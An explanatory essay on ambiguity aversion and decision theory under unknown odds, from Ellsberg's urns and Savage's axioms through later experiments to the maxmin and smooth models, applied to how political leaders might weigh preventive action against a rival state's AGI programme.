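# Ambiguity aversion and leaders' choices when threats cannot be quantified

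## What it means not to know the odds

Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to prefer a gamble with known odds to a comparable gamble with unknown odds. The modern idea dates from 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described a few bets on coloured balls in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He reported that most of the people he asked chose in a way that no set of probabilities can explain. Economists and psychologists call this the Ellsberg paradox.

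Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research centre that advised the US military. Moscati and Zappia (2024) recount in *Between Worlds* that he studied deterrence there and the uncertainties in the chain of command for using nuclear weapons under a possible Soviet threat. In his doctoral thesis, he wrote that in military research and development "uncertainty is the central fact".

Political leaders now face this kind of question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. If a rival state builds it first, the result might be anything from a temporary commercial lead to lasting domination, and nobody can give leaders reliable odds. Nobody can predict with much confidence what would happen if they tried to stop the rival by sabotage or force, either.

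### Risk and ambiguity

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished two ways of not knowing the future. Suppose a manufacturer insures a factory against fire and is also deciding whether to enlarge it. Fires are common enough for an insurer to count them across many similar buildings, so both parties can agree on the chance of one next year. No one can calculate the chance that the enlargement will be profitable in the same way. The manufacturer can estimate the profit from costs and demand, but the situation is almost unique, so no one can tabulate how often such estimates turn out wrong.

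Knight used "risk" for cases like the fire and "uncertainty" for cases like the enlargement. Decision theorists now mostly call the second kind "ambiguity", Ellsberg's word, or "Knightian uncertainty". Risk is uncertainty in which people know the probabilities of the outcomes or agree on them, and ambiguity is uncertainty in which they do not know the probabilities or dispute them.

The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp, and Knight did not claim that it was. He thought that a judgement with no basis of comparison probably never occurs. A manufacturer deciding whether to extend a factory could look up what share of extensions succeed, but Knight doubted that any manufacturer would act on that figure. The other factories may not be similar enough to this one.

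In the same year John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*, in which he distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence behind it. He imagined one urn with black and white balls in equal numbers and another with the two colours in unknown proportion. He argued that the probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but the weight differs. Ellsberg used nearly the same example forty years later. According to Moscati and Zappia, he recognised the debt to Keynes only when he was writing his thesis.

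By the 1950s, many theorists held that this kind of ambiguity makes no difference to how a rational person acts. Leonard Savage gave the fullest version of their argument in 1954. An observer can find out which of two events you think more likely by asking which you would rather bet on for the same prize. If your answers to many such questions satisfy Savage's consistency axioms, the observer can work out a probability for every event and describe you as choosing the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability). This holds even if you have no statistics and don't think you know the odds, because your choices show that you are acting on some odds. On this view, a leader who says that the threat from a rival's AGI is unquantifiable still implicitly assigns it a probability when deciding what to do.

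### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg looked for a case in which sensible people do not behave this way. His example has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each. The unknown urn may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

When Ellsberg asked people which colour they would rather bet on within a single urn, they typically had no preference. When he asked which urn they would rather draw from, most preferred the known urn for a bet on red, and most also preferred it for a bet on black. If these choices reflected the probabilities people assigned, they would have to think that red was more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, and that black was too. But the chances of red and black must add up to one in each urn, so both cannot be higher in the known urn.

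His other example challenges Savage's axioms more directly. It uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the remaining 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

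People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Ellsberg found that they very often take A and then D. The contradiction takes three lines:

1. Choosing A over B implies P(red) > P(black).
2. Choosing D over C implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
3. Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of line 2 leaves P(black) > P(red), the reverse of line 1.

No assignment of probabilities to the colours is consistent with both choices. Together they violate the axiom Savage called the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, A and B both pay nothing, and C and D both pay $100. Since a yellow ball makes no difference within either pair, the principle requires a person to ignore that outcome, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

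In each pair, people choose the bet whose odds they know. Bet A has exactly a one-third chance of winning, while B's chance could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Bet D has exactly a two-thirds chance, while C's could be anywhere from one third to one. Making yellow a winning color in both bets changes which one has known odds, because black and yellow balls total 60, while the total of red and yellow balls is unknown.

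Ellsberg put the questions to colleagues and to seminar audiences at Harvard, Chicago, Yale, RAND and elsewhere. This was not a controlled experiment, and he did not present it as one. He wanted to know whether people who understood the axioms would change their answers once he pointed out the conflict. Some, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, gave answers that already fit the axioms. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage himself by Ellsberg's account, violated them and kept to their choices after reflection. Their persistence is hard to reconcile with the view that ambiguity aversion is a slip in reasoning, and equally hard to reconcile with Knight's claim that a person who knows only that an urn holds both colours must, in practice, bet as though the chances were equal.

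### How ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are easy to confuse because both look like caution. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. This person knows the odds but dislikes the spread of outcomes. An ambiguity-averse person prefers an option with known probabilities to a comparable one with unknown probabilities, even when the possible outcomes are identical.

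Risk aversion cannot account for Ellsberg's results, and the algebra is short. Write u($100) and u($0) for the value that a person places on winning and on losing. The expected utility of betting on red minus that of betting on black comes to

[P(red) − P(black)] × [u($100) − u($0)].

The second bracket is positive for anyone who prefers $100 to nothing. Risk aversion affects its size but not its sign, so the choice between the bets depends only on the probabilities. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve use the same reasoning in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, where a subject's risk aversion doesn't matter because the only outcomes are winning and losing.

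Their design also measures the strength of the attitude by varying the share of red balls until a subject no longer cares whether to bet on red or on black. Someone who treats black and yellow (white in their version) as equally likely should reach that point when red makes up one third of the urn. A person who still prefers red when its share is below a third is giving up some chance of winning to know what the chance is. Ellsberg had informally noticed the same thing when many of his respondents stayed with the known urn even after he made its mix slightly unfavourable, at 49 to 51. Researchers still dispute how common and how strong the attitude is, and Binmore and colleagues found less of it than they expected.

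Evidence weakens the preference only slowly. Ellsberg asked people to suppose they had already drawn one red and one black ball, or two of each, from the unknown urn. They became somewhat more willing to draw from it, but would still pay much less for a bet on it than on the known urn.

### Why nobody knows the odds of a threat from AGI

Ellsberg meant his idea to apply beyond artificial examples like urns. He defined ambiguity as a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type and reliability, and on how far the sources agree. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if experts disagree. He named the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent as likely cases. A rival's AGI programme fits at least two of these, because it is a research project run by an opponent.

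A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. Preventive action is sabotage, cyberattack or military attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, before any attack by that rival is imminent. The term excludes pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack, as well as export controls and larger research budgets.

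The people who advise leaders on AI and security say that they are uncertain too. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in national security and found none who was confident of predicting the future or knowing the best course. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The second claim evidently still reaches people in office, though it was out of date by the time the paper appeared, and the paper itself describes models that solve certain advanced problems in mathematics. The paper also recommends closer work between governments and AI laboratories, so an emphasis on uncertainty suits OpenAI. But other groups with different interests describe much the same confusion.

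One of them is the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945. Its *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, sorts the debate into three camps. Some see a "mirage", overhyped systems that will disappoint. Some see a powerful but "normal" technology, comparable to steam or electricity, that will spread unevenly through institutions. Others see the beginnings of an "autonomous power" that may escape human control. How a leader judges a rival's AGI programme depends largely on which of these views the leader holds. If AGI is a mirage, the rival is mainly wasting money. If it is a normal technology, the programme is something to compete with. The programme starts to look like an emergency only on the "autonomous power" view. Knight's point about comparisons applies here, because analysts can compare AGI with electricity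 or, as Pruet and colleagues do, with the first years of the Cold War, and the evidence does not determine which comparison to use.

Numerical estimates of AI risk vary widely. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. Neither figure can serve as the odds of an AGI threat, because the study asked about catastrophe in general rather than domination by a rival state. But the gap shows how little the available evidence constrains estimates on a related question.

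A single probability can also hide how much the expert who gave it knows. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the chance of rolling a star at one third. But the three hidden faces could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the true chance could be anything from one sixth to two thirds. Lohn proposes that experts report three quantities that add up to one: how certain they are that an event will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they do not know. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has a settled view, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing. Both answers give a probability of 0.25, because the ratio of "for" to "against" is one to three in each, so a leader who receives only that figure cannot tell how much the expert knows.

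*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and holds that for the most advanced AI nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone give each a probability. With an urn of three colours, the possible outcomes are at least known. It seems right that any list of what AGI might do would be incomplete, though the main possibilities are fairly easy to name for the narrower question of whether a rival gains a decisive advantage.

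### Three separate unknowns

"The AGI threat" bundles together several things that a leader might be unsure about, and the evidence on each is different.

The first is whether and when AGI will arrive. Pruet and colleagues write that reasonable experts hold many competing estimates of when the important breakthroughs will come, and disagree over whether the current path can produce them at all. They add that past trends are often poor guides. Even the present state of the technology is hard to judge, because a model that fails a task when it reasons briefly may succeed when its operator pays for more computing time. An intelligence service trying to assess a rival's unreleased system faces both this problem and the rival's secrecy. Since AGI has no sharp threshold, two services with the same evidence could disagree about whether the rival had already achieved it.

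Whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage is a separate question. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that examine how rapid progress could turn even a small early lead into a decisive one. They also describe a hypothetical case, not meant as a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before by 2030. Before the last of the twelve nuclear-armed submarines that the United States plans to build had first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that boat's service life. Such submarines deter because they are hard to find, so Pruet and colleagues regard their ability to survive as central to strategic stability. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom they interviewed, holds instead that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed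 forces absorb it. If he is right, a rival could have AGI for years and gain rather little from it, and other states would have time to respond.

Uncertainty about these two questions multiplies. Suppose, for illustration, that advisers put the chance of a rival building AGI first within ten years at between 10 and 80 per cent, and the chance that this would bring a decisive advantage at between 10 and 50 per cent. The chance of both is then between 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) and 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). A range of probabilities like this one contains every probability that a decision-maker regards as consistent with the evidence. The highest probability is eight times the lowest for the first question, five times for the second, and forty times for both together.

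The remaining unknown is what preventive action would achieve or provoke. Knight observed that anyone who acts has to make two inferences, one about what would happen without interference and one about what the interference would change. The arrival of AGI and its consequences belong to the first, and the second is at least as hard. Sabotage of a data centre might delay the rival by years or by weeks. It might go unnoticed, or it might persuade the rival to hide its programme and speed it up. It might also start a war. Lohn lists the course of future conflicts and crises among the things experts do not know, and notes that simulations built on the Cold War may apply poorly to a world with several great powers. The Federation of American Scientists warns that waiting for better evidence may carry risks of its own, and advises policymakers to ask whether that evidence is likely to arrive before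 the outcome can no longer be changed.

A leader who fears a rival's AGI is hard to compare with the respondents to Ellsberg's urn problem, who could always choose a bet with known odds. The consequences of striking and of holding back are both ambiguous, so a dislike of unknown odds is not enough by itself to decide between them.

Some predict that leaders who do not know the odds will put off costly preventive action and stay with the default. Others predict the opposite, that leaders will focus on the worst outcome they can imagine and act to prevent it, however unlikely it is.

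## When people avoid unknown odds and when they prefer them

Experiments since Ellsberg's show that people's attitude to unknown odds depends on whether they stand to gain or lose, how likely the outcome seems, and how much they think they know about the subject. Both predictions, however, depend on people reacting to unknown odds in much the same way whatever is at stake.

Ellsberg's urn bets offered only gains, at moderate odds. According to *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, he noted in his thesis that people might prefer unknown odds when an event is unlikely, and several later papers confirmed this for events with a likelihood of 10 to 30 per cent.

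### Gains and losses, likely and unlikely

Ambiguity aversion is easiest to find when people stand to gain, which is the case Ellsberg studied. In *Off the charts*, L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion in every country when the students stood to gain, and much weaker aversion when they stood to lose.

The experiments that Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) surveyed in *Ambiguity attitudes* suggest a fourfold pattern. People tend to avoid unknown odds when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and to be indifferent to them or prefer them when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. This makes some intuitive sense, because someone with a good chance of a prize doesn't want to put it in doubt, and someone who faces a remote loss may worry that it is more likely than it seems. When a gain is unlikely or a loss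 is likely, people can hope that the true odds are better than they look. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same pattern with bets on stock indices, so it isn't limited to experiments that use draws from urns.

Earlier researchers often used different procedures for gains and for losses, which could have produced some of the differences. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, therefore tested all four cases with one design. Each of their 501 participants faced only one kind of bet. An opaque bag held 100 chips in an unknown mix of up to two colours (for moderate odds) or up to ten (for low odds). Participants picked their own colour before they heard the rules, so nobody could suspect the experimenters of stacking the bag against them. The alternative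 was a bag with exactly 50 chips of that colour for moderate odds, or 10 for low odds. Drawing the chosen colour won participants €20 in some groups and, in others, lost them the €20 everyone had received at the start.

Participants first chose between the two bags. They then compared the unknown bag with nine known bags whose odds rose step by step. The point where they switched showed which known odds they considered as good as the unknown bag. Kocher and colleagues counted a person as neutral if that point was consistent with valuing the two original bags equally.

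| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Neutral or close to it | Chose the unknown bag (neutral participants left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

The last column fits the fourfold pattern very well, but each of its figures comes from only 17 to 26 people. Most participants had no strong attitude to ambiguity. Among all participants, only Ellsberg's classic case produced aversion, and for unlikely losses 63 per cent preferred the unknown bag, the opposite of what the pattern predicts. The forced choice may explain some of this, because neutral people also had to pick a bag and might have picked either. The published version has a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2017),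 which is closer to the evidence.

Many real decisions can end in either a gain or a loss, so Kocher and colleagues ran three more groups in which participants could win or lose €10. When the odds were even, 34 per cent chose the unknown bag. When participants had a 10 per cent chance of winning and would otherwise lose, 67 per cent chose it. People who expected to lose preferred not to know the odds. That bet was the only one of the three for which both of the experiment's tasks produced the same clear result.

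### Treating unknown odds as closer to fifty-fifty

When people don't know the odds, they tend to treat an event's chances as closer to fifty-fifty than their own best guess. This tendency could produce most of the fourfold pattern. Researchers call it likelihood insensitivity because a change in how likely the event is has too little effect on how people act.

Suppose a person moves every uncertain estimate one fifth of the way towards 50 per cent, so that a best guess of 10 per cent becomes 18 and a best guess of 90 becomes 82. This person is then offered known odds equal to the best guess.

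- With an unlikely gain, the unknown odds feel like 18 per cent rather than 10, so they are attractive.
- With an unlikely loss, the same 18 per cent makes them worse than the known odds.
- With a likely gain, the unknown odds feel like 82 per cent rather than 90, so the person avoids them.
- With a likely loss, 82 per cent is an improvement, and the person prefers them.

This person neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity and still shows all four parts of the pattern.

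The participants in Kocher and colleagues' experiment who were not neutral behaved in roughly this way. For both gains and losses, the median participant valued the unknown bag with ten colours like a known bag with odds of 15 per cent, and the unknown bag with two colours like one with odds of 43 per cent. They seem to have misjudged the likelihood in the same way whether they stood to win or lose. In these small groups, however, the pull was towards something lower than 50 per cent, since a pull towards exactly 50 would have left the figure for two colours at 50.

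Baillon and colleagues (2012) treat insensitivity as a failure to understand uncertainty that comes before any preference. They distinguish it from a general dislike of ambiguity, and a person can have one without the other. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, confirmed that insensitivity also exists outside the student samples used in laboratories. People who were more insensitive were less likely to own shares or a private business, while ambiguity aversion was only weakly related to owning shares. If leaders resemble these people, difficulty telling a small chance from a moderate one may affect their decisions more than a dislike of the unknown.

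*Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* offers a rival explanation, tracing ambiguity aversion mainly to the discomfort of thinking about unanswered questions. On this account, people seek ambiguity in the rarer cases where thinking about such questions is pleasant, as it might be for someone holding a lottery ticket. When losses are likely, insensitivity implies that people will prefer unknown odds, while discomfort would seem to imply that they will avoid them, since few people enjoy wondering about a probable disaster. The choices of Kocher and colleagues' participants fit insensitivity better, but the loss at stake was only €10, so they may not show how people respond to a probable disaster.

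### Feeling expert

People often know something about the uncertain events in their lives, whereas nobody can be an expert on the contents of a sealed urn. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, compared bets on people's own judgements with bets on chance events that were equally probable. They found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable preferred to bet on their own judgement, and even paid a significant premium to do so, while people who did not feel knowledgeable preferred the chance event. A football fan who feels knowledgeable and puts a team's chance of winning at 60 per cent would therefore tend to bet on the team rather than on a lottery with a 60 per cent chance. Ambiguity aversion would predict the opposite choice, because the lottery's odds are exact and the fan's are a personal estimate.

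Heath and Tversky use credit and blame to explain the competence effect, which is people's preference for betting on subjects they know. If you know the subject, you can take credit for a win, and your expertise gives you some protection from blame if you lose. If you know nothing about it, you look foolish when you lose, and even a win seems like luck.

People who feel competent still show some ambiguity aversion. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) pointed out that most earlier tests had mixed ambiguity with other factors, such as whether people had control over the outcome. They separated these factors in three experiments and found that competence and ambiguity aversion had separate effects. In one experiment, participants preferred a clear bet on chance to an ambiguous bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about their ability.

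In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) proposed that ambiguity aversion arises when people compare an unclear prospect with a clearer one, or compare themselves with someone who knows more. Participants were ambiguity averse when they evaluated a clear bet and a vague bet together, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they evaluated only one of the two.

Both effects could matter a good deal in government. A president with a long career in foreign policy may feel able to judge how a rival would respond to sabotage but not whether the rival's AI programme will succeed. The competence effect implies that such a president would tolerate ambiguity about the response more readily than ambiguity about the technology, even if the odds are equally obscure. An adviser who trained as an AI researcher might have the opposite attitude. A leader may also mind the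 ambiguity of a rival's AGI programme more when a briefing sets it beside the rival's missile force, which analysts can count, or when the room is full of technical experts, because such comparisons make people averse to ambiguity. The same leader may mind it less when considering the programme on its own.

### Policymakers at the Paris climate conference

Few researchers have tested people who take part in government decisions. Berger and Bosetti (2020) did so in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewing 80 volunteers from 49 countries for about 15 minutes each at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Of these, 43 were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation. The term "policymaker" fits the other 37 only loosely, since they took part in the talks in other ways and included 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations and 10 academics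 or other researchers.

Each person chose red or black and won €50 if the ball drawn was that colour. Only one respondent in 50 played for real money, though nobody knew in advance who would. The experiment used four urns.

- The risk urn held 50 red and 50 black balls.
- The compound-risk urn held either 100 red balls or 100 black ones, depending on the toss of a fair coin.
- The experts' urn had unknown contents. One expert asserted that every ball was red, and another, with an equally good record, that every ball was black.
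- The ambiguous urn was the same as Ellsberg's unknown urn.

The respondents compared the risk urn with each of the others and had the option of saying they had no preference. Of the 80 respondents, 46 (57.5 per cent) preferred the risk urn to the ambiguous urn, 22 were indifferent, and 12 preferred the ambiguous urn.

Berger and Bosetti included the compound-risk urn to test whether people dislike ambiguity only because they miscalculate the odds. A bet on that urn wins half the time, as does a bet on the risk urn, so a person who can combine the two steps should be indifferent between them. Earlier researchers had found that people who dislike ambiguity often dislike compound risk as well, which suggested that they were just failing to do the calculation. In Paris, 41 of the 80 people were indifferent between the two urns. But of the 58 who were not neutral about ambiguity, 24 handled the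 compound risk correctly, so they could evidently do the calculation and still treated unknown odds differently from known ones.

People's attitudes to the experts' urn predicted their attitudes to ambiguity much better. Of the 41 people who avoided the experts' urn, 34 also avoided the ambiguous urn, compared with 12 of the other 39. When Berger and Bosetti put both measures into one regression, only the attitude to the experts' urn still predicted who was neutral about ambiguity.

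They also measured quantitative skill by how closely respondents followed the climate projections they had just seen when estimating future warming. Among the more skilled, 67 per cent were indifferent between simple and compound risk, against 35 per cent of the less skilled. But the more skilled were no closer to neutral about ambiguity. Of them, 79 per cent had a definite preference about the ambiguous urn, compared with 68 per cent of the less skilled, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents from the richer countries of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) also handled compound risk better than the rest but were no closer to neutral about ambiguity. Training officials in probability might therefore improve their calculations without changing how they feel about unknown odds.

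For comparison, Berger and Bosetti gave the same choices to 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan. The students were more averse to ambiguity, at 70.4 per cent, and also better at compound risk, which 70.9 per cent of them treated correctly. Payments differed between the two experiments, and two thirds of the students had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty, so the gap may not come from political experience. Still, there is no sign that people in public life are more averse to ambiguity than students.

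### From climate talks to security decisions

Berger and Bosetti tested only bets with even odds of a gain, where other researchers find the most ambiguity aversion. A leader worried about a rival's AGI is thinking about a loss, and may think its probability is far from one half. People in the study could also compare the unknown urn with a known one, but a leader considering preventive action has no known odds to compare with. Fox and Tversky's results suggest that comparing known and unknown odds causes some of the aversion.

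Berger and Bosetti concede that their urn experiments differ greatly from the decisions policymakers face at work, where the competence effect might change the result. They describe political elites as overconfident, which would make the effect stronger. They also say there is relatively little evidence that urn experiments predict behaviour elsewhere, and Trautmann and van de Kuilen found that evidence mixed. Some attitudes do carry over between similar decisions. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* reports that investors' ambiguity aversion is highly correlated across a familiar share, local and foreign stock indices and a cryptocurrency. This does not show that people who avoid ambiguity in urn experiments would also avoid it in decisions about war.

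The experts' urn is probably the most useful part of the study for security decisions. A leader who hears from one adviser that AGI is a mirage and from another that it will bring domination is in much the same position as the respondents who faced two confident experts with opposite opinions. Just over half of those respondents preferred known even odds to the experts' disagreement, but 16 of the 80 preferred the experts' urn. That minority matters more in politics than in a survey, because one person may make the decision and could share the minority's preference.

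### Ambiguity about a shared threat

Urn bets also leave out other people, whereas a leader's success against a threat often depends on what allies do. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on this problem with 1,500 people, representative of the Spanish population by region, age, gender and education. Participants formed groups of five, and each had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. They could secretly give up some of their money to protect the safe. If the group gave enough, the theft would probably fail and each person would keep the rest of their money; otherwise, everyone would probably lose everything.

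The experiment had four versions. Some participants knew that sufficient protection would prevent the theft nine times out of ten, while others knew only that it would do so at least eight times out of ten. Some knew that the protection would cost the group €5 or €10 with equal probability, while others knew only that it would cost one of those amounts.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues expected ambiguity to raise contributions because they assumed that people judge each option by the worst probabilities consistent with what they know. Suppose a person's four partners have contributed €8 in total, so that €2 more would certainly be enough for protection. With known odds, giving €2 leaves a nine in ten chance of keeping €3, worth €2.70 on average. Giving nothing is worth only slightly less, €2.50, because the €8 is enough only if protection costs €5, which leaves an even chance of keeping €5. When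 both the odds and the cost are ambiguous, the worst case for giving €2 is an eight in ten chance of keeping €3, worth €2.40. The worst case for giving nothing is that protection costs €10 and theft is certain, which is worth nothing, so a pessimist should contribute.

Ambiguity made no difference. People gave €2.72 on average, and the average in each of the three ambiguous versions was within about 10 cents of the average with known odds. With so many participants, a large effect would have shown up. People who showed ambiguity aversion in a separate test gave somewhat less than others, the opposite of what the pessimistic rule implies.

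Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that participants were already so unsure what their partners would do that further ambiguity made little difference. They also suggest that many people think about probabilities so roughly that "nine out of ten" and "at least eight out of ten" seem much the same. This is more plausible because the instructions never pointed out that odds were missing. Average contributions were also above the €2 each that would pay for the more expensive protection, so participants had little reason to give more. The stakes were a few euros, and an effect might appear if the stakes were higher or the ambiguity more obvious.

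A second experiment had a similar result. Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette (2024), in *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game*, put 192 students into groups of four that faced a climate disaster. Each student divided 25 tokens between mitigation, which made the disaster less likely for the whole group, and adaptation, which reduced only that student's own loss. Students put an average of 17.28 tokens into mitigation when the odds were known and 16.49 when they were ambiguous, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ambiguity-averse students again did less for the group and more to protect themselves than ambiguity-neutral students did. Van Driessche and colleagues think these students gave more weight to the worst possible odds, under which mitigation is worthwhile only if the others contribute a lot.

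Results vary between experiments. Van Driessche and colleagues cite one by Keser and Montmarquette in which ambiguity lowered contributions towards preventing a common loss, and one by Dannenberg and others in which people found it harder to cooperate when the amount needed was ambiguous. None of these results supports the idea that ambiguity alone leads people to act together against a threat. The people who disliked ambiguity most tended to leave the shared effort to others, which is a reason to doubt that alarm about AGI will hold an alliance together.

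### Two leaders facing the same ambiguity

Suppose two leaders have read the same vague intelligence about a rival's AGI programme. One guesses that the chance of it ending in domination by the rival is 10 per cent and the other guesses 70 per cent, but neither trusts their own guess. Each could sign an agreement with inspections that would set the chance at a known value equal to that leader's best guess.

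If both leaders move uncertain estimates one fifth of the way towards 50 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, the first treats the unknown threat as an 18 per cent chance and the second treats it as 66 per cent. The first would give something up to get the agreement. The second would rather keep the ambiguity, because it leaves room for hope that things are not as bad as they look. They have the same information and adjust their estimates in the same way, but their attitudes to the ambiguity are opposite because they started from different guesses.

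The evidence is better for the second leader than for the first. Kocher and colleagues' participants clearly preferred the unknown bag when they would probably lose €10, but the full sample did not avoid it when a €20 loss was unlikely. Kocher and colleagues tested no odds between 10 and 50 per cent, so their results don't show where the attitude changes. This makes the results hard to apply to AGI, because many estimates of the threat could fall in that range.

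A leader's choice also depends on how they see their current position. A leader who considers the present balance of power safe sees a rival's AGI as a possible loss. But if they are already sure that the rival will dominate, they may see even a doubtful attempt at sabotage as a small chance to avoid that outcome. Their situation then resembles the bet with a 10 per cent chance of winning and a probable loss, in which two thirds of the participants chose the bag with unknown odds.

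## How different decision rules treat the same unquantified threat

Predicting a person's decision depends on both their attitude to unknown odds and a rule that turns a range of probabilities into a choice. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which can lead to different choices about the same threat, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a leader fears that a rival's AGI programme will end in domination. If the leader waits, the loss is 100 units if domination happens and zero if it does not. The advisers' estimates of its probability, p, run from 1 to 40 per cent, and the leader's own best guess is 10 per cent. The leader could instead order a sabotage operation, which would end the threat for good but bring a guaranteed loss of 15 units. No real operation would be that dependable, and a later version of the example drops this assumption. The units measure how bad each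 result is, so they already include any dislike of risk, and only the attitude to ambiguity varies.

### Acting on a single best guess

To find the expected loss of an option, multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. In the example,

loss from waiting = 100 × p

loss from acting = 15

A leader who follows Savage replaces p with a single best guess, here 10 per cent, and acts only if that guess is above 15 per cent, so this leader waits. Bewley (2002) remarks in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty has no interesting consequences for such a person.

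### Judging by the worst probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, started from the person in front of Ellsberg's unknown urn. They suggested that this person has too little information to settle on one probability and so keeps a whole set of them in mind. The person values each bet by the lowest expected utility that it has under any probability in the set. In symbols, the value of an option f is

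V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], with the minimum taken over every probability P in the set C.

The person picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility, which is why economists call this the maxmin rule. "Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior" set out the model in 1989, and it became the most popular model of ambiguity aversion.

The maxmin rule explains the choices in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn experiment that violate Savage's axioms. In each pair of bets, a person following the rule takes the one with known odds, because the other has a lower worst-case chance of winning.

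Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people follow the maxmin rule exactly when their choices satisfy a short list of axioms, most of them standard. One of the two new axioms weakens Savage's approach by requiring only that a person's preference between two options never reverse when both are mixed with the same sure result. The other concerns hedging. Someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn may prefer to toss a coin for the colour, because the coin guarantees an even chance whatever the urn holds. The maxmin rule allows this preference, which Savage's theory rules out.

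For losses, the rule means choosing the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. Waiting has an expected loss of at most 100 × 0.40 = 40 and acting loses 15, so the maxmin leader acts. This decision depends on the top of the range, not on the best guess of 10 per cent. If the adviser who estimates 40 per cent resigned, and the next-highest estimate were 14 per cent, the leader would wait.

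The rule describes only some of the behaviour seen in experiments. It fits the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also used it to predict that ambiguity would raise contributions to the shared safe, but contributions did not rise. Nor can it explain why people in some experiments prefer unknown odds when a loss is likely.

A milder version, which economists name after Leonid Hurwicz, takes the best case into account as well. The leader gives a weight *a*, between zero and one, to the largest expected loss and the remaining weight to the smallest:

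loss from waiting = *a* × 40 + (1 − *a*) × 1

This exceeds 15 when *a* is greater than 14/39, or about 0.36, so a leader need not be especially pessimistic to act. For example, a leader who weights the best and worst cases equally compares 20.5 with 15 and acts.

### Weighing every probability in the range

The maxmin rule and its weighted version use only the two ends of the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let each probability count according to how plausible the person finds it. One of their examples is a manager who asks several experts about a venture, gets a different probability of success from each, and has some view of how credible each expert is. The value of an option is

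V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

Here μ(P) is the weight the person gives to the probability P, and φ is a curve describing their attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the person averages the probabilities and behaves as Savage recommends. An ambiguity-averse person has a concave φ, so an expert's bad forecast lowers their valuation of an option more than an equally large good one raises it.

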